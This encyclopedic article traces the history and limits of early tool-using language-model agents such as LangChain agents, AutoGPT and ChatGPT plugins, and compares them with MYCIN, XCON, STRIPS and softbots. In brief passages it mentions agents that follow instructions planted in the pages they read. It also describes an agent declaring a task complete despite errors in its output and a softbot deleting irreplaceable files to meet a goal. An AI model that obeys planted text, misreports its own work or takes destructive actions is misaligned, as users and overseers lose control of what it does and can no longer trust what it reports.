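# Limitations of tool-using language-model agents such as LangChain agents, AutoGPT and ChatGPT plugins

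## How LangChain agents, AutoGPT and ChatGPT plugins work

A tool-using language-model agent is a program that connects a language model to search engines, files or web services and lets the model choose, step by step, how to use them. The best-known early examples were the agents added to the software library LangChain in December 2022, the plugins OpenAI announced for its chatbot ChatGPT on 23 March 2023, and AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, released a week later. Users soon found that none of them could complete a long task alone. The systems lost track of earlier work, issued malformed commands, planned badly, based later steps on their own mistakes and followed instructions planted in the text they read.

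A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text. By predicting repeatedly, it can answer a question, write code or name an action. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A thousand tokens are roughly 750 English words. The prompt is the text given to the model in one call, and the context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account in that call.

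A language model on its own can only "emit text", as OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), and another process has to act on any instructions in the text. A tool call is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a search phrase or a file name, for other software to execute. In an agent loop, the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's next input. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness or sometimes the scaffold, builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, stores its notes and determines when the loop stops.

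The working definition of autonomy for these systems is finishing a task without a person's help. Some enthusiasts wanted more, and *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) collected systems that could act through tools and also "autonomously decide their own goals". The working definition is easier to test, because it only requires checking whether the task got done and whether anyone had to step in.

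### Forerunners

Researchers connected language models to outside programs before any of the three products existed. *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a design from AI21 Labs in which a neural network, called the router, sends each question to the module best able to answer it. Some modules are language models, and others are ordinary programs such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. A question that fits none of them goes to the general-purpose model. The design included ordinary programs because a model trained on old text has no access to today's exchange rate, and because GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, added two-digit numbers well but failed on most four-digit sums.

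The hard part was turning a question into input for the calculator. A calculator needs an exact expression, but a sentence about somebody dropping a ball only implies a subtraction. Karpas and colleagues therefore trained a seven-billion-parameter model to extract the numbers and the operation, and left the arithmetic to the calculator. After training only on single-digit additions, the system added numbers of up to nine digits without error, whereas GPT-3 unaided got 25.5 percent of four-digit sums and 9.3 percent of five-digit sums right. But a model trained on numerals scored only 15.6 percent when the test spelled the numbers out as words. Because the calculator does not make mistakes, all the errors came from wrong input to it. MRKL contributed this division of labour between model and program. One module's output could go to another module, but the design had no step in which the model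 revised its approach based on a result.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) supplied that step. At time t, the agent picks its next action based on its context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the list of everything it has observed and done so far. ReAct (for reasoning and acting) enlarges the set of possible actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is all of language. An action from L is a "thought", for instance a note that the last search found nothing useful and that another spelling might work. The thought is added to the context, where later steps can use it, but it doesn't change anything in the outside world or return an observation.

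ReAct, the basic method, requires no training. Yao and colleagues gave Google's PaLM-540B model one to six worked examples, and the model continued in the same format. For factual questions, it could search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, the model answered 27.4 percent correctly with ReAct, slightly fewer than the 29.4 percent it answered correctly by reasoning without tools. Yao and colleagues read 50 wrong answers from each method and attributed 56 percent of the failures without tools to invented facts, but none of ReAct's. ReAct's most common failure, at 47 percent, was bad reasoning, which included runs where the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

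The gains were clearer in tasks that required the model to act. In ALFWorld, a text game about finding and using household objects, the best ReAct prompt succeeded in 71 percent of games, compared with 45 percent for the best prompt without thoughts. In WebShop, a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, ReAct bought an item that met every requirement in 40.0 percent of attempts, compared with 30.1 percent without thoughts and 59.6 percent for human experts. These scores come from a 2022 model, but *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), on models for industrial 3D printing, still describes the same cycle of thought, action and observation, which runs until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

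In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the model itself to call tools, whereas ReAct relied on examples in the prompt. They had a model insert possible calls into a large body of ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. Specifically, they kept a call if L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ, where τ is a fixed threshold, L⁺ is the model's prediction error when it has both the call and its result, and L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call and with the call but no result. After training on the text with these calls, the model would write a call mid-sentence. Software then paused the model, fetched the result and inserted it, and the model continued writing.

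Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters and a calculator among its tools, solved 40.4 percent of the problems in ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems. GPT-3, about 25 times larger, solved 14.0 percent. But Schick and colleagues allowed only one call per input, to keep the model from calling tools endlessly, and they had sampled the training calls independently, so the training data had no examples of one tool's output feeding another. The model could not look up the date and then ask a question that depended on it. Toolformer's contribution was to have the model learn when and how to call a tool. In spring 2023 few builders of agents had followed this approach. *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Chen's review of several agents' code for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, still listed it as promising and underexplored.

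### LangChain agents

LangChain began as a side project. In *Reflections on Three Years of Building LangChain*, Chase (2025) recalls a Python package of perhaps 800 lines that collected patterns he had seen other programmers use. The first release, which LangChain dates to 24 October 2022, offered "chains", sequences of steps that the programmer fixes in advance. Agents, in which the model chooses the steps, followed that December and were built on ReAct.

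The prompt template for a ReAct agent in LangChain's *create_react_agent* has slots for the tools' descriptions, their names, the user's question, and a scratchpad of earlier actions and their results. It also specifies that the model should write a line beginning with "Thought", then one beginning with "Action" that names a single tool, then one headed "Action Input". The harness stops the model at the next heading, "Observation", because the model could otherwise continue the text with a plausible search result of its own.

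The harness then parses the text by looking for the expected headings and taking what follows them. According to LangChain's *agent* reference, the parser expects either an action with its input or a line headed Final Answer. If it finds an action, the harness runs the tool, writes the result after Observation, and sends the whole text to the model again. If it finds a final answer, the loop ends and the harness returns the answer to the program that requested it. Pinecone, a database company, published a minimal run in which the user asked for (4.5 × 2.1) to the power 2.2. The model named the calculator and copied out the expression, the harness returned a number beginning 139.94, and the model gave that number as its final answer.

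LangChain is a kit for building many different agents, with whatever tools the programmer supplies. Chen found that people had built a partial version of AutoGPT with it. The original ReAct function is still available, but LangChain now labels it older and "not well-suited for production applications" and recommends a replacement. The underlying loop of tool calls is still central, and in October 2025 Chase described it as "synonymous" with agents.

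### AutoGPT

AutoGPT is a single finished agent, with its commands and prompt already chosen. The user enters a name for the agent, a role and up to five goals, and the harness turns these into a long prompt for GPT-4, the OpenAI model released earlier that month. A developer on OpenAI's forum copied the prompt in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. It opens with the name, the role and an instruction to make decisions without seeking the user's help. It then lists the goals and several constraints, one of which is that short-term memory is limited to about 4,000 words, so the agent should save important information to files immediately. The next part is a list of twenty numbered commands, including "google", "browse_website", "write_to_file", "send_tweet", "do_nothing" and "task_complete". The prompt ends with advice on self-criticism and efficiency, followed by the required format of the reply.

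That format is JSON, a notation of named fields that programs can read easily. The reply must contain the model's current thought, its reasoning, a plan in short bullet points, a self-criticism, a sentence to say to the user, and exactly one command with its arguments. The harness also adds material that changes from call to call. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (Tebbs, 2023) reproduces a prompt from 18 April 2023 in which the format is followed by the date and time, a heading for events recalled from the agent's past, and the request "Determine which next command to use". Grootendorst's *Decoding Auto-GPT* shows that on the first round, when there is no past to recall, the harness inserts the words "I was created".

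From there AutoGPT follows the same cycle as ReAct, except that the model replies in a more elaborate format. The harness reads the command from the JSON, executes it, adds the reply and the result to the history, and calls the model again with as much of the history as fits in the context window. One command, "start_agent", starts a second model with its own prompt. The developer on the forum saw AutoGPT use this command while working on a short story about flowers. The model looked up what different roses mean, then started another agent to think of plots, but the new agent received none of the search results. The developer came to see these extra agents as a waste, because the first model could have made the same decisions itself.

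Chen noted that AutoGPT paused after each round for the user's input, which was then included in later prompts. Users could switch to a continuous mode, in which AutoGPT moved from one command to the next without waiting.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a user in April 2023 wants AutoGPT to find three laptops under 800 dollars and save them in a table. The commands and the reply format in this run are AutoGPT's own, while the replies and the products are invented. The user names the agent LaptopBot, describes it as an assistant that compares computers, and enters two goals: find three laptops that cost less than 800 dollars, and save their names, prices and memory to a file called laptops.csv. The harness wraps this in the standing instructions, adds "I was created", and makes the first call. The model returns:

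```json
{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need current prices for laptops.",
    "reasoning": "Prices change, so a search comes first.",
    "plan": "- search\n- read a review page\n- save the table",
    "criticism": "I must check every price against the limit.",
    "speak": "I will look for laptops under $800."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": {"input": "best laptops under $800"}
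  }
}
```

The search uses only the last four lines of content. The harness sends the phrase "best laptops under $800" to the search engine and gets back a list of page titles and addresses. It then calls the model a second time, sending the standing instructions again along with the first reply and the list of pages. The model outputs the command "browse_website" with two arguments: an address from the list and the question of which laptops cost less than $800.

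A review page can be longer than the context window, so the harness has GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, summarize it with the question in mind. The summary lists the Alder 14 at 649 dollars with 16 gigabytes of memory, the Birch 15 at 729 dollars with 8 gigabytes, and the Cedar 13 at 849 dollars. The third call contains this summary instead of the full page. Only two of the machines qualify, so the model should open another page. In this run it does, and it finds the Dogwood 14 at 779 dollars with 16 gigabytes.

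In the fourth call the model has three suitable laptops in its prompt. It replies with "write_to_file", the name laptops.csv, and the full text of the table as an argument:

```text
Name,Price,Memory
Alder 14,649,16 GB
Birch 15,729,8 GB
Dogwood 14,779,16 GB
```

The harness writes the file and reports success. On the fifth call the model returns "task_complete" with a reason, and the program shuts down. If each prompt had 3,000 tokens and each reply 300, the five calls would have cost about 54 cents at GPT-4's lowest price in spring 2023, not counting any charge for condensing the pages.

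The run goes well because the model got each step right. The harness checked only that it could read the JSON and execute the command. If the model had wrongly listed the Cedar at 749 dollars in the table, the harness would still have written the file, and the same model that made the mistake would have declared the task complete. If the record of the second page had dropped out of the prompt, the model might have opened the page again, which is how AutoGPT came to get stuck in loops. LangChain published the start of a similar, real run from its own version of AutoGPT, which was asked for a San Francisco weather report. The model planned to search and then write the report, and its reply included a reminder that the information had to be accurate, but no separate check confirmed that it was.

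### ChatGPT plugins and the question of who closes the loop

With ChatGPT plugins, the model does much less on its own. A company that wants ChatGPT to reach its web service writes a technical specification of the service and a small file called a manifest. In OpenAI's to-do list example, the manifest contains a description for people, another for the model, and the address of the specification. Users choose which plugins to switch on when they start a conversation, and ChatGPT adds the documentation for those plugins to the prompt. If a request seems to need a plugin, the model writes a call to it, OpenAI's software sends the call to the service, and the response goes into the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Willison (2023), a programmer who had a working plugin for his own database software a day after the announcement, described the responses as material for further answers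 "in the current conversation".

The first plugins came from twelve outside services, including the travel company Expedia, the restaurant booking site OpenTable and the calculation engine Wolfram. OpenAI ran two more itself and restricted both. Its web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its code interpreter ran Python in a sealed environment with no internet connection. Any action on a user's behalf was supposed to come at the user's "explicit request".

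All three designs give a model text and have software execute what the model writes. They differ in what happens after a result comes back. In a LangChain agent, the harness feeds the result to the model and repeats until the model gives a final answer, so the loop usually spans one question. AutoGPT's harness does the same for an entire assignment, and the model decides when the assignment is over; at most, a person approves the next command. With a plugin, the model may make one or more calls before answering the person, who then decides what happens next. The person has to notice if the answer is wrong or incomplete and send another message.

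The word "agent" fits plugins only loosely, but Konwinski listed them beside AutoGPT and LangChain, and Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, included them alongside LangChain in a survey of agents. The newsletter traced the word to reinforcement learning, where an agent is anything that takes in the state of its surroundings and acts on them. A plugin call meets that definition, but a person is present throughout the conversation, so a plugin's failures there are weak evidence about how agents behave unsupervised. LangChain agents provide better evidence for short tasks, and AutoGPT for long ones.

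AutoGPT was also the one that caught the public's attention. On GitHub, a code-sharing site where users bookmark projects with stars, Changelog Nightly (2023) counted 2,104 stars on 2 April, three days after the release, including 1,509 added that day. *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (Rajpurohit, 2023) showed 59,090 by 14 April. According to Sequoia Capital, AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on 21 April, which placed it ahead of the programming language Go. Growth has since slowed sharply. Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* page gives 188,200 stars for late November 2026, with 826 added over the previous two months.

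AutoGPT's GitHub stars show interest rather than use, since many people starred it without giving it a real task. Its developers called it "just an experiment" on the project's front page, preserved in a copy of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, and warned that it might do poorly in complex business settings. They invited anyone who found that it did well there to send in their results. Systematic tests came later. In June 2023, Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, still cited the lack of benchmarks as a reason for doubt about what such agents could do, and tested them in WebShop and ALFWorld, where Yao and colleagues had tried out ReAct.

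## How they differ from expert systems and other rule-based agents

Programs that choose their own actions are much older than language models. From the 1970s to the 1990s, researchers built them from hand-written rules and logical descriptions. The best-known kind was the expert system, which reasons with if-then rules taken from human specialists. Other programs planned robot movements, sequenced arriving aircraft or used internet services on a person's behalf. The agents of 2023 replaced most of the hand-written knowledge with a model trained on text. This let them attempt far more kinds of request, but they lost several checks built into the older programs.

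### MYCIN and XCON

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on antibiotics for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. In 1975 it had 200 rules, according to Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, and by 1978 it had almost 500. One of them, slightly reworded, uses the Gram stain, a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups:

```text
IF    the organism is Gram-negative
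AND   it has the shape of a rod
AND   it grows in oxygen
THEN  conclude with certainty 0.8 that it belongs
      to the Enterobacteriaceae family
```

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (disproved) and +1 (known to be true). The specialist who supplies the rule also supplies this number. Facts about the patient have certainty factors too. In Shortliffe's example the stain has a certainty of 1.0, the shape 0.8 and the growth in oxygen 0.6. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three as the certainty of the whole premise and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

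CF(conclusion) = CF(rule) × min(CF₁, CF₂, CF₃) = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

If any of the three had been 0.2 or less, MYCIN would have treated that condition as false and drawn no conclusion from the rule.

MYCIN worked backward from a goal. It started with a rule about whether the patient had an organism that required treatment, collected the rules that could establish this, and then did the same for each of those rules' conditions. It asked the physician when it needed a laboratory result or when no rule could supply the answer. The physician could type WHY to see the chain of rules that had led to a question. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, argued that both experts and non-experts would more readily accept a program that could explain its advice.

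XCON worked in the other direction, from the facts toward a result. It configured VAX computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation by adding any parts missing from a customer's order and drawing diagrams of how everything fitted together. A typical machine had about 90 components. XCON was also called R1, and McDermott's *R1* (1980) describes its repeating cycle. The program compares its rules with working memory, a description of the partly configured machine, and finds all the rules whose conditions hold. It then executes one of them, which changes working memory, so different rules match in the next cycle. For example, one rule applies when a certain kind of disk drive has no controller and two suitable controllers are free, and it assigns the drive to both.

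By June 1980 the expert system XCON had 772 rules. On average, any of three rules could follow a given rule, so trying every sequence would have required an enormous search. XCON rarely had to try alternatives, because its rules' conditions were specific enough to pick out an acceptable next step in all but one part of the job. In a trial in late 1979, six experts checked its configurations for 50 orders and found 12 errors in its knowledge. The developers corrected the rules responsible, and XCON then configured all 50 orders correctly.

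But maintaining the rules was expensive. *Configuration with R1/XCon*, a set of university lecture notes, credits the program with processing 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, but lists costly rewriting among its shortcomings.

### Planners, intentions and softbots

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, made plans for a mobile robot that moved between rooms and pushed objects around. As Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, explain, the program describes the world as a set of logical statements and each possible action as an operator. The operator for pushing an object, with its terms spelled out, is:

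```text
push(k, m, n)     push object k from place m to place n
  Precondition:   robot_at(m) and at(k, m)
  Delete list:    robot_at(m), at(k, m)
  Add list:       robot_at(n), at(k, n)
```

The precondition is what must be true before the robot can push the object, and the two lists are the effects. If M is the set of statements before the action, D the delete list and A the add list, the set afterwards is M′ = (M \ D) ∪ A. Statements on neither list stay as they were. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), an earlier technical note, adopted this convention because a previous system had needed extra statements for everything an action left unchanged, such as the position of a box when the robot moves.

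Suppose the robot is at a, a box is at b, and the goal is to have the box at c. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal already holds. When that fails, it looks for an operator whose effects would help complete the proof, and finds push(box, b, c). The precondition of this operator is that the robot is at b, so this becomes a subgoal, which the operator goto(a, b) achieves. The plan is to go to b and then push. STRIPS works this out using its description of the world, before the robot moves.

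The world can change while a program is planning or carrying out its plan. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) gives the example of an air traffic system, then on trial at Sydney airport, that had to put arriving aircraft in order while the wind kept changing. Recalculating after every change would take too long, but following the original plan to the end could mean acting on old information. The paper's belief-desire-intention design separately stores beliefs (the program's information about its surroundings), desires (its objectives) and intentions (the course of action it has currently chosen). The program keeps to its intentions until a condition set by the designer is met. A "single-minded" agent, for instance, gives up a plan when its beliefs change enough, while an "open-minded" one also does so when its objectives change. According to the survey *BDI Agent Architectures*, this model,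 which started from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 work, underlies much of the research on autonomous agents over the following 30 years.

The closest forerunner of AutoGPT was the Internet Softbot, or software robot, from the University of Washington. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a program that used email, file transfer and online directories under the control of a planner. The user described the goal in a form, and the softbot selected which tools to use and in what order. To send budget memos to someone called Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, it ran a command that listed every Mitchell there, and prompted the user to choose only if it found more than one.

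Each tool had a description much like a STRIPS operator. For netfind, which finds people's email addresses, the preconditions included the person's name and either their city or institution. If the softbot didn't have the institution, it could search a bibliographic database for a report by that person, take the institution from the report and then run netfind. It could also switch to another service when one was down.

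The softbot's planner was formally guaranteed to find a plan if one existed and to produce only plans that would achieve the goal, as long as certain explicit assumptions held. But a correct plan could still do damage. Etzioni and Weld gave the example of a softbot that is asked to bring disk use below 90 percent and deletes irreplaceable files. They proposed that the softbot should refuse to make destructive changes, but they had not yet implemented this. A person also had to write a logical description of every new tool. The work led to a startup, Netbot, which the web company Excite bought in 1997, as Etzioni recounts in *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup*.

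### Six points of comparison

The older systems differ a good deal, but on six points they are more like each other than like the agents of 2023.

| | Rule-based systems and planners | Agents of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the knowledge sits | In rules and action descriptions that people write and can read one by one | Mostly in the model's learned weights, with instructions and tool descriptions in the prompt |
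| How the program picks the next action | It matches rules against the facts or searches for a plan | The model generates text that names an action |
| What makes an action legal | Its conditions hold in the program's record of the world | The harness can read the command and run it |
| Where the program keeps state | In a structured record that it updates as it goes | In the text of the prompt, and sometimes in files |
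| How it explains a decision | It shows the rules or the plan it used | The model writes a reason |
| How it fails | It finds no rule or plan, or applies a rule where it doesn't fit | It may attempt the task anyway and get it wrong |

The most important difference in practice is how each system checks whether an action is legal. AutoGPT's harness checked only the action's form, whereas a STRIPS precondition checks whether the situation permits the action. In the laptop example, a precondition could have blocked writing the file unless every price in the table matched a recorded price.

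Such a check depends on the accuracy of the record. If someone moved the box without updating STRIPS's record, the program would still plan to push it from the old place. Rao and Georgeff call their agent's information "beliefs" rather than knowledge because it describes only the likely state of the world. Even so, a separate record makes some mistakes easy to avoid. MYCIN stores each answer from the physician, so it doesn't ask again when another rule needs the same fact. AutoGPT had no such safeguard against opening a page twice.

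Explanations also differ in how closely they are tied to the decision. MYCIN translated its rules into English from the same data structures it used to reason, so a physician could see the condition that led to a question. In AutoGPT's replies, the reasoning came before the command and could influence it, but the harness didn't check that the command followed from the reasoning, so a sensible explanation could come with a bad command.

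### Rebooking a cancelled flight

Suppose a passenger writes: "The airline cancelled my flight to Denver tomorrow. Get me there before my meeting at four." An invented softbot-style program for this job could have the following operator:

```text
rebook(p, old, new)
  Precondition:   holds(p, old) and cancelled(old)
                  and same_route(old, new)
                  and seat_free(new)
                  and arrives_by(new, latest_arrival(p))
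  Delete list:    holds(p, old), seat_free(new)
  Add list:       holds(p, new)
```

The passenger has to fill in a form instead of sending the message. They enter the booking number and the latest acceptable arrival, which they set at 15:00 to leave time to reach the meeting. The program looks up the booking, confirms the cancellation and then searches for flights. The search returns a full flight arriving at 12:50 and two flights with seats, arriving at 14:40 and 15:50. Only the 14:40 flight satisfies every precondition, so the program books it and updates its record.

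If the second flight had also been full, the program would have reported that it could find no plan. It wouldn't have suggested flying to Colorado Springs and taking a bus, because it had no operator for buses. To add one, a programmer would have to describe what a bus journey requires and what it changes.

A 2023 agent could start from the passenger's own words. It might use its tools to look up the booking, search for flights, choose the one that arrives at 14:40 and rebook the passenger. If no flight was suitable, it could suggest the bus without new code. It might also ask where in Denver the meeting was.

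But the model could choose the flight that arrives at 15:50, reasoning that this is before four. The airline's software would accept the booking, since the flight has a free seat and the airline has no record of the meeting. It would probably reject a request for the full flight. The service behind a tool can catch actions that break its own rules, but not valid actions that are wrong for the user. The planner avoids the late flight only because the passenger turned "before my meeting at four" into an exact time, a task the language model was supposed to take over.

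### Did language models cure brittleness?

The main complaint against expert systems was that they were brittle. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called them brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't recognize their own limits. His main example was MYCIN. Within its field, it scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. But if a user entered a bacterium outside its vocabulary, it replied "unrecognized response".

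MYCIN failed more seriously with an organism it did recognize. Told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die first. McCarthy explains in *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, that cholera causes a fatal loss of fluids while the antibiotic is still working. MYCIN could not represent this because its rules went straight from facts about the patient to a treatment without predicting the treatment's effects.

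McCarthy doubted that more rules of the same kind would be enough. People know that objects often make a noise when they collide, and can use this fact to make a noise, avoid making one, or explain one they have heard. A production rule, the kind of if-then rule used in MYCIN, contains a fact only as part of one procedure. He acknowledged that brittleness might matter less when a competent person was in charge. A physician would presumably know that the diarrhea needed treatment too, and some of the experts he asked thought MYCIN would be fit for doctors to use if someone kept it up to date.

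In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) agreed with McCarthy about the problem and proposed a remedy. When people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on general facts, common sense and analogies with other subjects. A doctor who sees no obvious treatment for a disease might think of it as an enemy and try to contain it. The CYC project therefore set out to write down a large body of general knowledge over the following decade. Lenat and colleagues thought that machine learning and language understanding had trouble scaling up because they lacked such a foundation. Language models later acquired much of this general knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone writing it down as rules.

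This largely dealt with the first of the two weaknesses McCarthy described, because a language-model agent can take a request in almost any words and a programmer can add a tool by describing it in English. The second weakness remained. For example, the calculator system from AI21 Labs failed on most sums when the test spelled out the numbers. Numerals and number words mean the same thing to a person, and the model's output gave no sign that it couldn't reliably handle the words.

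More recent models are much better, but they still have this kind of problem. *AI Agents vs. Agentic AI* (Sapkota, Roumeliotis and Karkee, 2025) lists invented facts, sensitivity to the wording of prompts, limited planning and a lack of causal understanding among the challenges for agents built on language models. It reviews other work, so it is better evidence that these failures persist than of how often they occur in the models of late 2026.

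Failures of a learned model are also harder to foresee. An engineer could read the conditions of XCON's rules and see that it had no rule for a new component. Reading the rules didn't reveal every mistake, and the experts found the 12 errors only by checking finished configurations, but they could then identify the rule behind each error. A language model has no such list of conditions, so its developers have to rely much more on testing, and a test with one wording may be little evidence of how the model will handle another. The agents of 2023 had this uncertainty and also lacked checked preconditions and a structured record of state. They could write malformed or invented tool calls, and often nothing checked that the steps of their plans would work together.

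### The case that the contrast is overdrawn

The harness around a language model is a rule-based program. A programmer wrote the rules LangChain's harness follows to run a tool or end the loop, and can read and change them. They could also add a rule that blocks a rebooking unless the old flight is cancelled and the new one arrives on time. So the agents of 2023 lacked such preconditions because of how people built them, not because language models make these checks impossible.

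*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) compares the language model itself to a production system, which applies if-then rules repeatedly, as MYCIN and XCON do. A production rule recognizes a pattern in memory and makes a change. A language model receives a text X and extends it to XY, with a probability P(Y | X) that depends on what it has learned. In an agent loop, the new text becomes part of the input for the next step, much as a change in XCON's working memory determines which rules match next. On this view, the model resembles a production system whose rules come from training and whose choices are partly random.

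Researchers had long built cognitive architectures by adding memory, learning and decision-making to production systems. Sumers and colleagues suggest that similar controls could turn language models into agents, and propose a framework called CoALA. As *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) summarizes it, CoALA divides an agent's memory into working, long-term and procedural memory (knowledge of how to do things). It separates internal actions, such as reasoning or updating memory, from external actions, such as calling a tool. The agent proposes possible actions, evaluates them and selects one. In this scheme, ReAct's "thoughts" would be internal actions and its searches external ones.

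CoALA only partly matches the older architectures. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) compares it with Soar and ACT-R, two classical cognitive architectures. Soar has a formal mechanism, called chunking, for turning the results of its problem solving into new rules, while CoALA doesn't prescribe one. ACT-R uses explicit formulas to calculate the activation of items in memory, while CoALA relies mainly on prompts and the model's replies.

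The comparison with production systems describes the agent's cycle well and gives designers a reason to bring back explicit memory and a separate step for evaluating actions. It explains less about the language model, which differs from older rule-based agents more than the harness does. XCON's developers could open the rule that had caused an error and rewrite it, but a language model's tendency to check whether a flight is really cancelled is spread across a very large number of weights, and no developer can look it up as a single rule.

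### "AI agents" and "agentic AI"

Sapkota and colleagues propose a different division, between two kinds of system built on language models. An "AI agent" is a single system that uses tools to carry out a well-defined task, such as sorting email. "Agentic AI" consists of several specialized agents that divide up a goal, communicate and coordinate their work, with memory that persists over time. An example is a group of research assistants that share out a project. Sapkota and colleagues class AutoGPT as an AI agent and date the move to agentic AI to late 2023.

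The distinction between AI agents and agentic AI is useful for problems of coordination, because several agents can misunderstand one another or pass on each other's errors, which a single agent can't. But the boundary is hard to apply even to AutoGPT, which worked on broad goals rather than well-defined tasks, could save notes to files, and could hand part of the work to another model with its "start_agent" command. The features that define agentic AI don't always occur together, since a single agent can have lasting memory and a group of agents can work without any. Sapkota and colleagues also use "agentic AI" more broadly in their introduction, where they contrast it with the rule-based systems of earlier decades.

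Their history of the terms is doubtful too. They say that the term "AI agent" was introduced in 1998, but Etzioni and Weld had already called their softbot an "AI agent" in 1994. *Intelligent Agents on the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1995) surveyed the "myriad ways" researchers were using the word "agent", and compared some programs to backseat drivers and others to taxi drivers. Groups of cooperating agents were not new in 2023 either, since research on multi-agent systems goes back well before language models. Chase's usage also does not match the taxonomy, because he treats any language model that calls tools in a loop as an agent, whether it works alone or with others.

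## Stateless operation and lost memory

The agents of 2023 lacked the structured records of STRIPS or XCON, and they often repeated a search or opened the same page twice. *Thoughts on LLM Agents*, an undated essay, compares a language model to a tireless polymath with anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new memories, who forgets everything after about ten minutes. The comparison fits the symptoms, but it combines several limitations that have different causes and remedies.

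### Four meanings of "stateless"

A language model keeps nothing between calls, so each call starts from the same model and whatever text the harness sends. If the harness leaves out the result of a search, the model has no record of the search. The models behind LangChain agents, AutoGPT and ChatGPT plugins all worked this way, as do the models of 2026. Many providers now briefly save the intermediate results of processing a prompt and charge less when the next prompt begins with the same text, but that text is still part of the model's input.

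The context window is also limited. In spring 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 English words, which had to hold both the input and the reply. When the record of a task outgrows the window, the harness has to shorten it or leave parts out.

Statelessness can also mean that nothing carries over from one session to the next. In LangChain, it was up to the programmer to add memory. LangChain's *How to add SharedMemory to an Agent and its Tools* explains how to give an agent a memory of the conversation and let one of its tools read it. Without this memory, an agent started each question with an empty scratchpad.

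By default, AutoGPT erased its store of past steps each time it started. According to the *Memory* page of its documentation, users who kept the store in the database program Redis could change a setting to preserve it, but the other storage options had no such setting. Files the agent had written stayed on disk, but a new session didn't automatically read them. ChatGPT could use the results of earlier plugin calls for the rest of the conversation, but not in the next one. The service behind a plugin could keep its own records, so a to-do list could still exist the next day even though ChatGPT had no record of adding to it.

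Finally, the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change with use. An agent could make the same mistake every day for a month, and the model would be the same at the end. The agent improved only when a company released a new model or somebody changed the prompt or the harness, which is still usually the case.

| | LangChain agents | AutoGPT | ChatGPT plugins |
|---|---|---|---|
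| The model keeps nothing between calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The context window has a limit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing carries over between sessions | Yes, unless the programmer added storage | Mostly: files remained, and Redis could keep the store | Yes, apart from the outside service's own records |
| The weights don't change with experience | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What it costs to resend the past

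Because the model keeps nothing between calls, the harness has to send the history again at every step. Suppose each step adds 500 tokens to it. The first call sends 500 tokens, the second 1,000, the third 1,500, and the sixteenth 8,000. An 8,192-token window then has no room for another step. The total input over n steps of s tokens each is

s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n(n + 1) / 2

which for 16 steps of 500 tokens is 500 × 136 = 68,000 tokens. At GPT-4's 2023 price of 3 cents per thousand input tokens, that comes to 2.04 dollars. Only 8,000 of those tokens are different from one another, and sending each of them once would have cost 24 cents. The total also grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. In a window large enough for 32 steps, the input would add up to 264,000 tokens, nearly four times as many.

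AutoGPT had less room than this. In a preserved copy of its code, the harness reserves 1,000 tokens for the reply and allows up to 2,500 for the standing instructions, the date and the recalled memories. If those used their full allowance, an 8,000-token limit left 4,500 tokens for recent messages, or about nine steps of 500 tokens each. A 4,000-token limit, typical of GPT-3.5 at the time, left only 500 tokens, enough for about one step. The harness added messages from newest to oldest until the next one no longer fitted, then left out that message and everything older.

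Once the context window is full, the price per step stops rising. In *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, Xiao (2023) assumed that each call used 8,000 tokens, 6,400 in the prompt and 1,600 in the reply. Each call would then cost 28.8 cents, and a small task of 50 steps would cost $14.40. Xiao also criticized AutoGPT because it could not save a successful series of actions as a reusable procedure. A user who had paid $14.40 for a Christmas recipe would have to pay the same again for a Thanksgiving recipe, even though only the name of the holiday had changed.

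### AutoGPT's memory

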